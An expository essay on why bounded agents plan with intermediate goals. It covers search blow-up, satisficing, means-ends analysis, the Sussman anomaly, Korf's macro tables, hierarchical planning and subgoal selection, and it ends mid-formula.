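# Intermediate goals as planning heuristics for bounded agents

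## Why a bounded agent cannot plan all the way to its goal

An intermediate goal is something an agent aims at because reaching it should help with something later. A chess player who wants checkmate first tries to win a rook, and a couple who want a house start by saving for a deposit. An agent is anything that chooses its actions by what it expects them to lead to, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Agents like these spend much of their effort on intermediate goals, mainly because they lack the time, memory and computation to work out a complete course of action from the present to their final goal. An agent with these limits is called a *bounded agent*.

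### How fast the possibilities multiply

In a planning problem, a *state* is a complete description of how things stand at some moment. An *action* turns one state into another. The *transition function*, which Russell and Subramanian set out formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. A *plan*, in the simplest case, is a sequence of actions, and it succeeds if carrying it out from the present state ends in a state the agent wants. *Search* means finding such a sequence by examining the states that actions lead to.

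Suppose the agent can choose among b actions in every state (the *branching factor*), and the outcome it wants lies d actions away (the *depth*). There are b one-step plans, and each can continue in b ways, so there are b² two-step plans and b^d plans of d steps. An agent that searches exhaustively has to examine about b^d plans, and every further step multiplies the work by b. When b is 30, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further in the same time.

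In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) give the example of planning a holiday in an exotic country, where the tree of choices is both too wide and too deep to search. With ten options for each day of a two-week trip, there are 10^14 itineraries, and a planner who could judge a million of them every second would need about three years. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe found that an agent with a small search budget generally does best to sample few options at each level so that it can reach deeper levels, though this leaves nearly all of the tree unexamined.

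The classic figure comes from chess. Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), reckoned with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence roughly 10³ possibilities for one move by each side, and with games of about 40 such pairs. That gives 10^120 variations from the opening position. A machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need, by Shannon's estimate, over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The estimate is generous to the machine; the arithmetic gives about 10^106.)

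An agent can improve on exhaustive search by noticing when two sequences lead to the same state. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 possible positions, which is far fewer than the number of possible move sequences but still too many to search. A better general method seems unlikely to be found. STRIPS is a standard notation for planning problems, in which a state is a list of true or false facts and each action has preconditions and effects. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that every other PSPACE-complete problem translates into it efficiently (*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$*, 2026). No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. Deciding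 whether there is a plan within a given length is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026).

These results are about the worst case. Many real planning problems have structure that makes them much easier. When intermediate goals help, they do so by exploiting that structure.

### The ideal of the best action

Decision theory has a standard account of what an agent would do if computation cost nothing. Each available action a may lead to various outcomes o, with probabilities P(o|a), and the agent attaches to each outcome a number U(o), its utility. The expected utility of the action is

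EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the ideal agent picks the action for which this is highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) works through a small case. A sister has pneumonia. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the choice is easy. It is easy because there are two actions and two outcomes, and somebody has already supplied the probabilities.

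At any realistic size, both the maximum and the expectation take too much computation. To find the maximum, the agent must compare b^d courses of action. To find the expectation for just one course, it must sum over every possible outcome, and if each action can have c different results, a course of d actions can have up to c^d outcomes.

Uncertainty also enlarges the set of plans worth comparing. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* points out that a conditional plan, which specifies what to do after each possible outcome, often beats any fixed sequence. With three actions, two possible results for each, and five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 fixed sequences. A conditional plan has to specify an action at 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 points, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, conditional plans.

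Working out even a single probability can take more computation than it is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Strictly, the theory requires the bettor to compute the digit, because it follows logically from things the bettor already knows. But doing so is foolish if the computation costs more than the prize.

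Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. Having the agent also decide how long to deliberate doesn't solve the problem, because that decision is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, applies the standard to the agent's program rather than to each choice. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its particular machine in its particular environment. By this standard, an agent that uses intermediate goals may be doing what it should, even when one of those goals leads to a bad choice.

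### Good enough instead of best

Economists assumed an agent that knows its options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out to replace this "global rationality" with rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He named the idea *bounded rationality* in 1957.

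His main simplification is to let the pay-off take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent first picks a set of satisfactory outcomes. Then it looks for an action whose possible results all fall inside that set and stops at the first one it finds. In 1956 he called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Selling a house illustrates the calculation a bounded agent avoids. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. On any given day, the lowest price worth accepting equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing and continuing optimally. Computing that price requires the probability distribution of offers for every later day, which Simon's seller does not have. Instead, the seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it in response to the offers received until one meets it. In general, this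 threshold, or *aspiration level*, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon also tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10^24 legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. He then chose a set of "clearly won" positions and looked for a move that reached one of them whatever the reply, which cut the number of variations to fewer than 100 in each case. Two positions and a rough count are weak evidence for the size of the saving, but the gap is 22 orders of magnitude, so the saving would be large even if the estimate were far off.

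Satisficing alone does not solve the problem of depth. The agent can settle for a satisfactory outcome, but it still has to judge whether an action leads to one, and it cannot do that if every such outcome is forty moves away. In the chess trials the target was a won position, which comes some way before checkmate, so the method already relied on an intermediate goal. Later in the same paper Simon makes the idea explicit. He suggests splitting the pay-off of each choice into what the agent gets immediately and the position in which the choice leaves it for the future, as with savings or ready cash. The agent has to estimate the value of that position, because calculating it exactly would require planning past its horizon.

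*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models a similar agent, which searches until it has used up its search budget, then carries out a partial plan towards a promising state it found during the search.

### Terminal and intermediate goals

A *terminal goal* is something an agent aims at for its own sake. An intermediate goal, by contrast, can lose its point when its expected consequences change. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who wants chocolate pockets the car keys in order to open the car and drive to the supermarket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. They no longer have a reason to take the keys, open the car or make the drive, but they still want chocolate, so they turn to the pizza delivery service for it.

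A goal can be terminal for one agent and intermediate for another, and people are often unsure which kind their own goals are. Someone who wants a gun ban in order to reduce crime may discover, on reflection, that reducing crime was itself a means to something else. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a bounded agent needs an explicit terminal goal, but an intermediate goal only has to serve some later goal.

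The formula for expected utility relates actions to outcomes and contains no intermediate goals. Yudkowsky argues that intermediate goals become useful when some state B tends to lead to C, however the agent got to B. An agent that wants C can then work out how to get to B and, separately, how to get from B to C, without examining every complete route. On this view intermediate goals are "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". An agent with unlimited computation would still pass through intermediate states, but it would not need to aim at any of them.

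### Three kinds of intermediate goal

A traveller is walking through unknown country to a town on the far side of a mountain range. If she chooses among four directions every hour and the journey takes sixty hours, there are 4^60 possible routes, or about 10^36. She also does not know how long the journey will take. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls such an agent an indefinite horizon planner, which must look a finite number of steps ahead but does not know in advance how many. She can aim for three kinds of nearer goal.

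A traveler crossing a ridge can see a pass and head for it. The pass is a *subgoal*, a definite state or condition to reach. She will know when she has reached it, and she can then stop thinking about it and plan the descent. The subgoal also splits one long search into two shorter ones.

If cloud hides the ridge, she can still try to gain height. Any way over the range goes through high ground, so other things being equal she is better placed at 1,500 metres than at 900. Height is a *positional advantage*, meaning something she can keep improving with no set point at which it is complete. She can use height to compare two places she might be in an hour, even when she cannot trace a route from either to the town.

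Or she can go back to the last village and buy a map. This takes her further from the town for half a day, but it improves her *strategic capacity*, her general ability to bring about whichever outcomes she turns out to want. Strategic capacity includes resources, options, knowledge and skill at planning. *P₂B* (Kumar and Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the pursuit of instrumental goals as passing the buck, because an agent that cannot reach its final goal by any obvious action hands the problem to something better placed to solve it, usually its own future self. Here, the traveller hands the problem to her future self, who can plan better because she has a map.

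The three differ in whether they stay useful if she changes her destination. Suppose she hears that her friends have moved to another town, on the near side of the range. Reaching the pass is now worthless to her, and the height she has gained may be a nuisance, but the map is as useful as ever if it shows the new town. The distinctions are not perfectly sharp, since buying a map is a definite event that she can tick off like any subgoal. Buying it counts as building capacity because of what she wants the map for.

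### Why these goals are heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that takes little effort to use and usually helps, but can be wrong. All three of the traveller's goals fit that description. She can see at a glance whether the ground rises, but working out whether it leads to the town would take the whole calculation she is trying to avoid. The goals usually help because most passes lead across the mountains, and the goals depend on that regularity.

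Any of them can fail her. The pass may be full of snow, the slope she is climbing may end at a cliff, and the map may be thirty years old. Shannon said that the maxims of chess likewise have "only [...] a kind of statistical validity", and he expected that there would always be counterexamples. Philosophers who write about means and ends also allow for failure, since a means need only have some chance of helping to bring about the end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013).

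A subtler failure occurs when the agent reaches the intermediate goal in a way that spoils the later one. The same entry describes Kenny, who needs a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would provide the bread but use up the flour for the cake. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver gets into the car by tearing off its door with a steam shovel. An agent that treats an intermediate goal as a heuristic keeps track of the later goal well enough to notice such cases. This checking also takes computation, so a bounded agent cannot do it at every step.

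How much search does the traveller save by heading for the pass, and could a badly chosen subgoal add more work than it saves? She also has to identify the pass on the skyline, decide how much of the route beyond it to plan in advance, and judge how readily to abandon it in bad weather. Rules like "gain height" may be less reliable in chess or in strategy, where an opponent is trying to make them misleading. Theorem-proving programs and language-model agents face these choices too, and their results show which ways of choosing subgoals work. Two more fundamental disputes are whether an agent guided by nearer goals also needs an explicit terminal goal, and whether it should treat strategic capacity as a goal, since a traveller could keep collecting maps and never set out.

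## How subgoals cut the cost of search, and when they raise it

The traveller in the mountains, choosing among four directions every hour, faced about 10^36 possible routes to a town sixty hours away. If she knows that the pass lies thirty hours away, halfway along a good route, she can plan the way up to the pass and the way down from it separately. Each search covers 4^30 routes, for a total of about 2 × 10^18. That is still far more than she could examine, but the single subgoal has cut the number of routes to search by a factor of more than 10^17.

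### Several short searches instead of one long one

An exhaustive search for a plan of d steps costs about b^d, where b is the branching factor. If subgoals divide the way into k legs of equal length, each leg takes d/k steps and costs about b^(d/k), so the whole search costs about

k × b^(d/k).

The costs of separate legs add up, whereas every further step within a leg multiplies the cost of that leg by b. With ten actions and twelve steps the figures are:

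| Legs | Steps in each leg | Plans examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 120 |

The first subgoal provides most of the reduction in search. Spacing matters too, because the longest leg accounts for nearly all the search. With ten options at each step, three legs of two, two and eight steps require examining about 10^8 nodes, over three thousand times as many as three legs of four steps each.

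The calculation holds only if the agent already knows the subgoals. There are about 10^6 six-step plans from the start, and an agent that doesn't know which of them ends at the right halfway point has to continue searching from all of them. That comes to 10^6 × 10^6 plans, as many as it would search without subgoals. A hint that narrows the candidates to a thousand reduces the total to about 10^9.

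The subgoals also have to lie on a good path, but they can reduce search even when they lead to a long detour. If each of the three legs takes six steps instead of four, the agent examines 3 × 10^6 plans and ends up with a plan of eighteen steps instead of twelve. With eleven steps per leg, it still searches less than it would without subgoals, but its plan is 33 steps long. The subgoals increase the amount of search only when each leg reaches twelve steps. A mediocre subgoal therefore tends to lengthen the plan well before it increases the search needed to find one. A subgoal from which the agent can't reach the goal is worse, because the agent has to abandon it and start again.

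Finally, whatever the agent achieves on one leg must still hold on the next. The traveller stays across the pass once she has crossed it, but later steps undo many other subgoals.

### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, generates its own subgoals. Its user describes the possible states and the available actions, called *operators*. The user also supplies a procedure for finding differences between two states and a table of which operators may reduce each difference, as the University of Texas at Austin's notes *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explain. In a method called *means-ends analysis*, the program repeatedly looks for a difference between the current state and the state it is trying to reach, and for an operator that reduces that difference.

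Suppose a robot has to bring a box from a storeroom to an office. GPS compares the present state with the goal and finds that the box is in the wrong room. The table lists pushing as an operator that changes a box's room. But the robot is in the corridor and can only push a box it is standing next to, so GPS sets a subgoal of getting the robot to the box. The table lists walking as an operator that changes the robot's position, and if the storeroom door is shut, opening it becomes another subgoal. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* describes the basic rules as transforming one object into another, reducing a difference, and applying an operator, and in this example each of these tasks leads to the next.

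The method reduces search because the program considers only operators that bear on a difference it has found. The size of the reduction depends on the table and on the order in which the program removes the differences. For problems like the robot's, a good order is easy to find: the robot goes to the box's room, moves the box to its destination, and then goes wherever it should end up. Korf (1983) notes in *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* that LAWALY, a planner that used subgoals in such an order, solved robot problems more than ten times faster than the STRIPS planner did with a library of stored action sequences.

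Subgoals are *serializable* if the agent can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved. The General Problem Solver (GPS) needs subgoals of this kind.

### The Sussman anomaly

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, so the natural subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

If the agent starts with "A on B", it takes C off A and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B there at once, but C is still on A, so it has to take B off again to reach A. This problem, in which neither order works, is known as the *Sussman anomaly*, after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER could solve it only in a mode that left finished subgoals unprotected. HACKER's plan took five actions: clear A, put A on B, clear B, put B on C, put A on B. The best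 plan takes three: clear A, put B on C, put A on B.

In the three-action plan, the agent achieves "B on C" between the two actions that achieve "A on B". Several researchers in the mid-1970s wrote planners that could interleave actions this way. Korf points out that it is simpler to add the subgoal "C on the table" and achieve it first. The agent then puts B on C and A on B without undoing anything, so the conflict came from the original choice of subgoals.

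A serializable set of subgoals can be much harder to spot. The Fool's Disk puzzle has four concentric disks, each with eight numbers around its edge, and the player turns the disks until each of the eight radial rows adds up to 12. Solving the rows one at a time fails in any order. A program by George Ernst and Michael Goldstein found three subgoals that work. The player first makes the sixteen numbers on the horizontal and vertical diameters add up to 48. The player then turns disks only by 90 degrees, which cannot change that total, until each diameter adds up to 24. Finally, the player makes only half turns, which keep each diameter's total the same, until every row adds up to 12.

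Four disks with eight positions each have 8^4 = 4,096 arrangements. With the subgoals, the player decides in each of three stages only whether to turn each disk, which gives 2^4 = 16 possibilities per stage. If no stage needs redoing, the player tries at most 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 arrangements.

### Rubik's Cube and the failure of obvious progress

Rubik's Cube is a much harder case than the blocks. A solved cube has every small cube, or *cubie*, in its right place and the right way round, so the obvious subgoals are to place the cubies one at a time. But once a player has placed a few, placing the next generally means moving those again. Every published solution known to Korf (1985, *Macro-Operators*) breaks earlier subgoals. Exhaustive search is impractical because the cube has about 4 × 10^19 states, and a computer trying a million twists per second would need about 700,000 years on average.

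Korf adds that serializable subgoals for the cube do exist: "reach a state one move closer to the solution", then one move closer again, and so on. A player could achieve these in turn without undoing any. However, nobody can recognise such a state without searching exhaustively or consulting a complete list. Any solvable problem has perfect subgoals in this sense, but a bounded agent needs subgoals it can recognise with little computation.

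An agent without good subgoals might still make progress by some measure of how close it is, as the traveller does when she gains height. Korf tested four such measures on the 2×2×2 version of the cube. It has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a program to work out the true distance of each one from the solution. The average distance was 8.76 moves and the largest was 11. The measures were:

- the number of cubies both in the right place and the right way round;
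- the same count with place and orientation scored separately;
- the number of neighbouring pairs correctly placed relative to each other;
- the total number of moves the cubies would need if each could move independently.

None of the measures Korf tested on the cube tracked the distance to the goal. For almost every score on every measure, the states with that score were on average within 10% of 8.76 moves from the solution. The main exceptions were the states that looked closest to solved, which were further away than average. Someone who tries to get more and more cubies right is therefore following a rule that gives no information about how many moves remain. Korf had looked for the best measures he could find, and he concluded that any useful one would probably be complicated.

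### Breaking subgoals and restoring them

People do solve the cube, usually after weeks or months of effort, by memorising sequences of twists. A *macro-operator*, or macro, is a fixed sequence of actions that an agent treats as a single action. Saul Amarel, who discussed the idea in 1968, compared macros to well-chosen lemmas in mathematics. Each macro in Korf's Macro Problem Solver may temporarily undo earlier subgoals, but by the end it restores them all and achieves one more.

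The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame with one empty square, illustrates how a macro works. Suppose the empty square is in the centre, tiles 1 and 2 are in place in the top row, and tile 3 is in the middle of the bottom row but belongs in the top right corner. The macro for this case has twelve moves. Tile 1 leaves its place on the fourth move and tile 2 on the fifth. Tile 3 slides along the top row into its corner on the ninth. Tile 2 returns on the tenth move and tile 1 on the eleventh, and the twelfth brings the empty square back to the centre. A player who refused to disturb tiles 1 and 2 could not get tile 3 into its corner, but a player who knows the macro can move them knowing that they will be back in place by the end.

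The program stores its macros in a table with a column for each tile and a row for each square where that tile might be. It solves a puzzle without searching, by finding the empty square and applying the macro listed for that position, then finding where tile 1 is now and doing the same, and so on through the columns.

The size of the table explains why the method works on large problems. The empty square can be in nine places. Once it is in the centre, tile 1 can be in eight places, the next tile in seven, and so on down to three, after which the last two tiles must be right. The puzzle therefore has

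9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440

states, but the table has only

9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 42

entries. Seven of these are for pieces already in place and require no moves, which leaves 35 macros. The number of states grows as a product and the table as a sum, so the gap widens with the size of the puzzle. For the full 3×3×3 cube, 238 macros cover all 4 × 10^19 or so states.

The program also has to find the macros, which it does in one search outward from the solved state. It can halve the depth of that search because any macro that returns certain cubies to their places has a first half that moves them to some arrangement and a second half that brings them back. The second half, run backwards, moves them from their places to that same arrangement. So the program lists only sequences of half the length and looks for two that leave those cubies in the same arrangement. One followed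 by the reverse of the other is a macro. For macros of length d, this reduces the number of sequences to search from about b^d to about b^(d/2). The search was still too large for seven of the full cube's macros, so the program built them by joining others together, which made most of them 14 moves long although 12-move versions were known. Learning the whole table took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the time.

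With the finished table, the program averaged 86.38 moves to solve the full cube, compared with 125 for ten people who could solve it. The human figure comes from an informal survey, so the exact margin means little. Using a table for the Eight Puzzle, the program averaged 39.78 moves, close to the 38 that ten people averaged in a psychological experiment.

Not every problem allows such a table. The agent must be able to order the components so that the effect of every action on a component depends only on that component and the ones before it. On the cube any order works, because where a twist sends a cubie depends only on where that cubie is. In the Eight Puzzle a tile can move only when it is next to the empty square, so the empty square has to come first. Whether a suitable order exists also depends on how the agent describes the problem. If it records which tile is in each square, instead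 of which square each tile is in, no order works.

### Stepping stones

Korf proposes a measure of how much help a set of subgoals gives. The *subgoal distance* between two successive subgoals is the number of actions needed to get from the first to the second, starting from the least convenient state that satisfies the first. The difficulty of a problem with subgoals then depends on the largest such distance. Korf compares this to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the difficulty lies in the widest gap between stones and the width of the stream matters little. If D is the widest gap, n the number of components and B the branching factor, the time to learn a full table grows in proportion to

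n × D × B^(D/2).

Building the table takes about as long as solving one puzzle by ordinary search with the same subgoals, so the agent recovers that time almost immediately if it meets the problem again.

In the Eight Puzzle, the hardest state is 30 moves from the solution, but the widest gap between successive subgoals is 14 moves, so subgoals cut the length of the longest search by about half. On the 2×2×2 cube they do not shorten it, because the hardest state is 11 moves from the solution and the longest macro also takes 11 moves. An agent solving the cube only once would therefore gain little from placing the cubies one by one. The benefit comes from solving it repeatedly, because the same 75 macros work for more than three million states.

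Subgoals also make solutions to the small cube longer. Solutions from the table average 27 moves, about three times the optimum of 8.76. Each macro is as short as it can be, but the shortest solutions do not pass through states in which first one cubie is right, then two, then three. In the worst case, a solution can be as long as all the subgoal distances added together.

Reordering subgoals may or may not shorten solutions. Korf tried 25 random orders on the small cube, and solutions averaged 28.39 moves, with less than ten per cent variation. In the Eight Puzzle, a deliberately bad order raised the average from 39.78 to 58.06 moves. He also found in his thesis that even randomly generated subgoals sometimes give an efficient strategy. It seems that on puzzles like these, the spacing of the subgoals can matter more than whether they look like progress.

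### Taking subgoals from a simplified problem

In *hierarchical planning*, the planner ignores some of the problem's conditions, solves what is left, and uses the states along this abstract plan as subgoals for the full problem. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. Its planner can leave out the doors at first because the robot can open them later. If the task is to close a particular door, though, the planner should not leave out the doors, so the right simplification depends on the task.

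Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that in the best case a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, go through the derivation. Suppose the full solution has n steps and the abstract plan has √n steps, each of which leaves a gap that takes √n steps to fill. If b actions are available at each step, the planner makes √n + 1 searches and examines about b^√n plans in each. For a 16-step solution with ten actions available at each step, that is 5 × 10^4 plans instead of 10^16.

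With more levels, the searches become shorter. If each level only doubles the length of the plan, no search goes deeper than two steps. The planner makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 searches of 100 plans each, or 1,500 plans in all. For a solution of 32 steps instead of 16, it makes 31 such searches, so its work roughly doubles. Without a hierarchy, the number of plans would rise from 10^16 to 10^32.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The number of levels must grow with the logarithm of the solution's length, and the subproblems must all be the same size. The finished plan must be longer than the best one by at most a constant factor, and the planner must never have to revise a subproblem it has finished. Knoblock (1990) conceded in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that these assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

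The Tower of Hanoi meets all of these conditions. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The most abstract version of the problem contains only the largest disk, and each further level adds the next largest. In Montgomery and Durfee's tests, computing time grew exponentially without this hierarchy, but in proportion to the length of the solution with it.

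This contrast depends partly on the search used for comparison. Seven disks take 127 moves, so the number of possible move sequences is enormous, but the disks have only 3^7 = 2,187 legal arrangements. A search that records the arrangements it has visited never needs to examine more than those. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, likewise found that the benefit depends mainly on how much of the space the planner would otherwise have explored. The reduction in search was exponential for breadth-first search, which goes through the space level by level, and smaller for depth-first search, which follows one line as far as it goes before trying another.

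### When the gaps interact

Knoblock's program ALPINE builds hierarchies automatically, and it reduced search considerably in the domains he tested. It ensures that filling in details never changes a condition the abstract plan has already established, which amounts to serializability between levels, but it does not guarantee that the planner can fill in the details.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, examined what happens when the assumptions fail. With b actions available at each step, filling a gap of k steps requires searching about b^k action sequences. If r gaps interact, so that the planner has to fill them together, it has to search about b^(rk). Take the 16-step solution again, with ten actions available at each step and four gaps of four steps. Filling the gaps separately requires searching 4 × 10^4 sequences. If two of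 them interact, that pair alone requires 10^8. If all four interact, the planner has to search 10^16 sequences, as many as without subgoals, in addition to the work of making the abstract plan.

The other danger is an abstract plan that cannot work however it is filled in, such as a route through a locked door that has no key. The planner must then find another abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang modelled this with a probability that the planner can fill in a given abstract plan at the next level. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) summarises their findings. The expected search is linear when this probability is close to 0 or 1, but rises considerably in between, because a hopeless plan wastes little search if it fails at once and much more if it survives for several levels. In experiments with two existing planners, Bacchus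 and Yang found that hierarchies in this middle range sometimes made planning slower than having no hierarchy.

### An exponentially longer plan

Bäckström and Jonsson showed that subgoals can do great harm even when the planner never has to backtrack and filling in details never disturbs the abstract plan. Their example amounts to a stack of paired switches, all off at the start. The agent can flip the switches in the bottom pair at any time. In every higher pair, it can flip the left switch only while both switches in the pair below are on, and the right switch only while both are off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair.

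With two pairs, the good plan takes four moves. The agent flips the top right switch while the bottom pair is still off, then turns on the two bottom switches, then the top left one. If it goes for the top left switch first, it needs six moves, because it has to turn on the bottom pair, flip the top left switch, turn the bottom pair off again and flip the top right one.

The order matters more as the number of switches grows. With the good order, every extra pair adds two moves, because the agent has to switch the pair on only once. With the bad order, the agent has to switch the pair below on and later off, and each time it has to do the same to the pair below that. If L(n) is the length of the plan for n switches, the good order gives L(n) = 2 + L(n − 2), which is n moves. The bad order gives L(n) = 2 + 2 × L(n − 2), which is 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 moves. For 20 switches, the good order takes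 20 moves and the bad order takes 2,046. For 40 switches, they take 40 and 2,097,150.

The two hierarchies differ only in which switch of each pair comes first. Every leg of the bad plan is as short as possible, and the agent never undoes a condition from a higher level, so checking the plan leg by leg would reveal nothing wrong. Knoblock's assumption about the length of the finished plan fails, but the agent can hardly test that assumption without knowing how long the best plan is.

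A program also cannot easily avoid the bad order. Neither ALPINE nor Highpoint, an improved version by Bacchus and Yang, has a rule that favours one hierarchy over the other, so each may produce either. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that choosing, among the orders ALPINE allows, one that permits a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. A planner called SNLP, which uses no hierarchy, solves the switch problem in polynomial time if it reuses actions already in its plan before adding new ones. On this problem, an agent would do better with no hierarchy than with one picked at random.

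### How hard ordinary goals are

Worst cases like the switches do not show how often subgoals cause trouble in practice. Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012), in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, studied this on standard planning test problems. They define a problem's *width*, which measures how complicated its intermediate goals must be for each to be only one action from the last.

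Suppose block B has two other blocks on top of it and the agent wants B on the table. It can aim first to hold the top block, then to have that block on the table, then to hold the second block, and so on until B is on the table. Each of these subgoals is a single fact, and one action leads from each to the next along a shortest path, so the problem has width 1. If some of the subgoals take two facts together to describe, the width is 2. A problem of small width has perfect subgoals with short descriptions, whereas Korf's perfect subgoals for the cube, each one move closer to the solution, are useless because describing them would take a complete list of states.

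Lipovetzky and Geffner's search method, Iterated Width, exploits this without knowing what the subgoals are. It first runs a search that keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. With n possible facts, it keeps at most about n states. If this fails, it starts again and keeps only states that contain a new pair of facts, which limits it to about n² states. If that fails too, it tries triples, and so on. The search ignores how close a state is to the goal.

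Lipovetzky and Geffner took test problems whose goals had several conditions and split them into 37,921 problems with one condition each. Averaged over the domains, the method solved 37% of these in its first round, with single facts, and 51% in its second, with pairs. Fewer than 12% needed further rounds. Within the same limits on time and memory, it solved 34,627 of the problems, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. More than half of the problems come from a single easy domain, so the averages over domains are the better guide, but they also show that a single condition is usually easy to achieve. Most of the difficulty in these tests comes from having to achieve several conditions together.

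That suggests achieving the conditions one at a time, as a version of the method called Serialized Iterated Width does. It searches until one more condition holds along with all the earlier ones, then starts a new search from that state. As with Korf's macros, earlier conditions may lapse during a search as long as they hold again at the end. On 50 blocks problems, its plans averaged 48 actions, compared with 123 for a planner guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. On 30 elevator problems, it solved 27 and the other planner solved 16. But having to preserve earlier conditions makes each new one harder to achieve. In the Eight Puzzle, placing one tile never required combinations of more than two facts, but placing a tile and ending with the earlier tiles also in place sometimes required combinations of four.

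The method commits to each state it reaches, and some of those states are dead ends. A quick test rules out some states from which the remaining conditions can't be reached without undoing finished ones, but it misses others. In the Floortile domain, robots paint a floor and cannot step on painted tiles, so a robot that paints in the wrong order can shut itself off from the rest of the floor. Taken singly, 96% of Floortile's goals have a measured width of 1 and the rest have a width of 2, but neither planner solved any of the 20 complete problems.

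## How a bounded agent chooses its subgoals

Well-spaced subgoals can reduce search exponentially, but the agent usually has to find them first, which also takes computation. It should look for subgoals only if it expects them to save more computation than it uses to find them.

### What a subgoal has to repay

A subgoal cannot make the shortest route any shorter. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof. If an agent could reach the goal through an intermediate point in fewer steps than the shortest route takes, that path would be shorter than the shortest route, which is impossible. Any benefit of a subgoal must therefore come from making a route easier to find or follow.

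Some good subgoals even lengthen the route. *A space of goals* mentions a mountaineering technique for poor visibility called *aiming off*, in which walkers head to one side of their destination. Suppose a walker in fog is looking for a hut beside a stream. If she heads straight for the hut and misses it, she won't know which way to turn when she reaches the stream. If she aims well to the left of the hut, she walks further but needs much less information to find it, because she knows to turn right at the stream and follow the water.

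Finding the best subgoals can be harder than solving the original problem. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) studies *options*, which are courses of action, such as "go to the door", that a planner can treat as single steps. It shows that, even when every action has a predictable result, it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning algorithm finish within a given number of passes. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed multiple of the smallest.

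An agent that faces a problem only once should therefore not search exhaustively for the best subgoals. Subgoals can still help if the agent will reuse them across many problems, or if it can find fairly good ones with little computation.

### Resource-rational task decomposition

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory, called *resource-rational task decomposition*, of which subgoals an agent should choose given that planning takes computation. In one example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office, a trip she has rarely made. She knows the way to a café and can easily work out the rest from there, so she plans to go by the café even if a slightly quicker route exists.

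The theory has three levels. At the lowest, a planning algorithm looks for a route from a state s to a subgoal z. It returns a plan π of length |π| after a planning time t, and both may vary from one attempt to the next. The value of the leg is the average of

r(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × (−|π| − t),

where P(π, t | s, z) is the probability of getting that plan after that time. Long plans and long planning both lower the value.

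At the middle level, the agent has a set Z of possible subgoals and strings some of them together to reach its goal g. The value of being at s is

V(s, g) = max [ r(s, z) + V(z, g) ],

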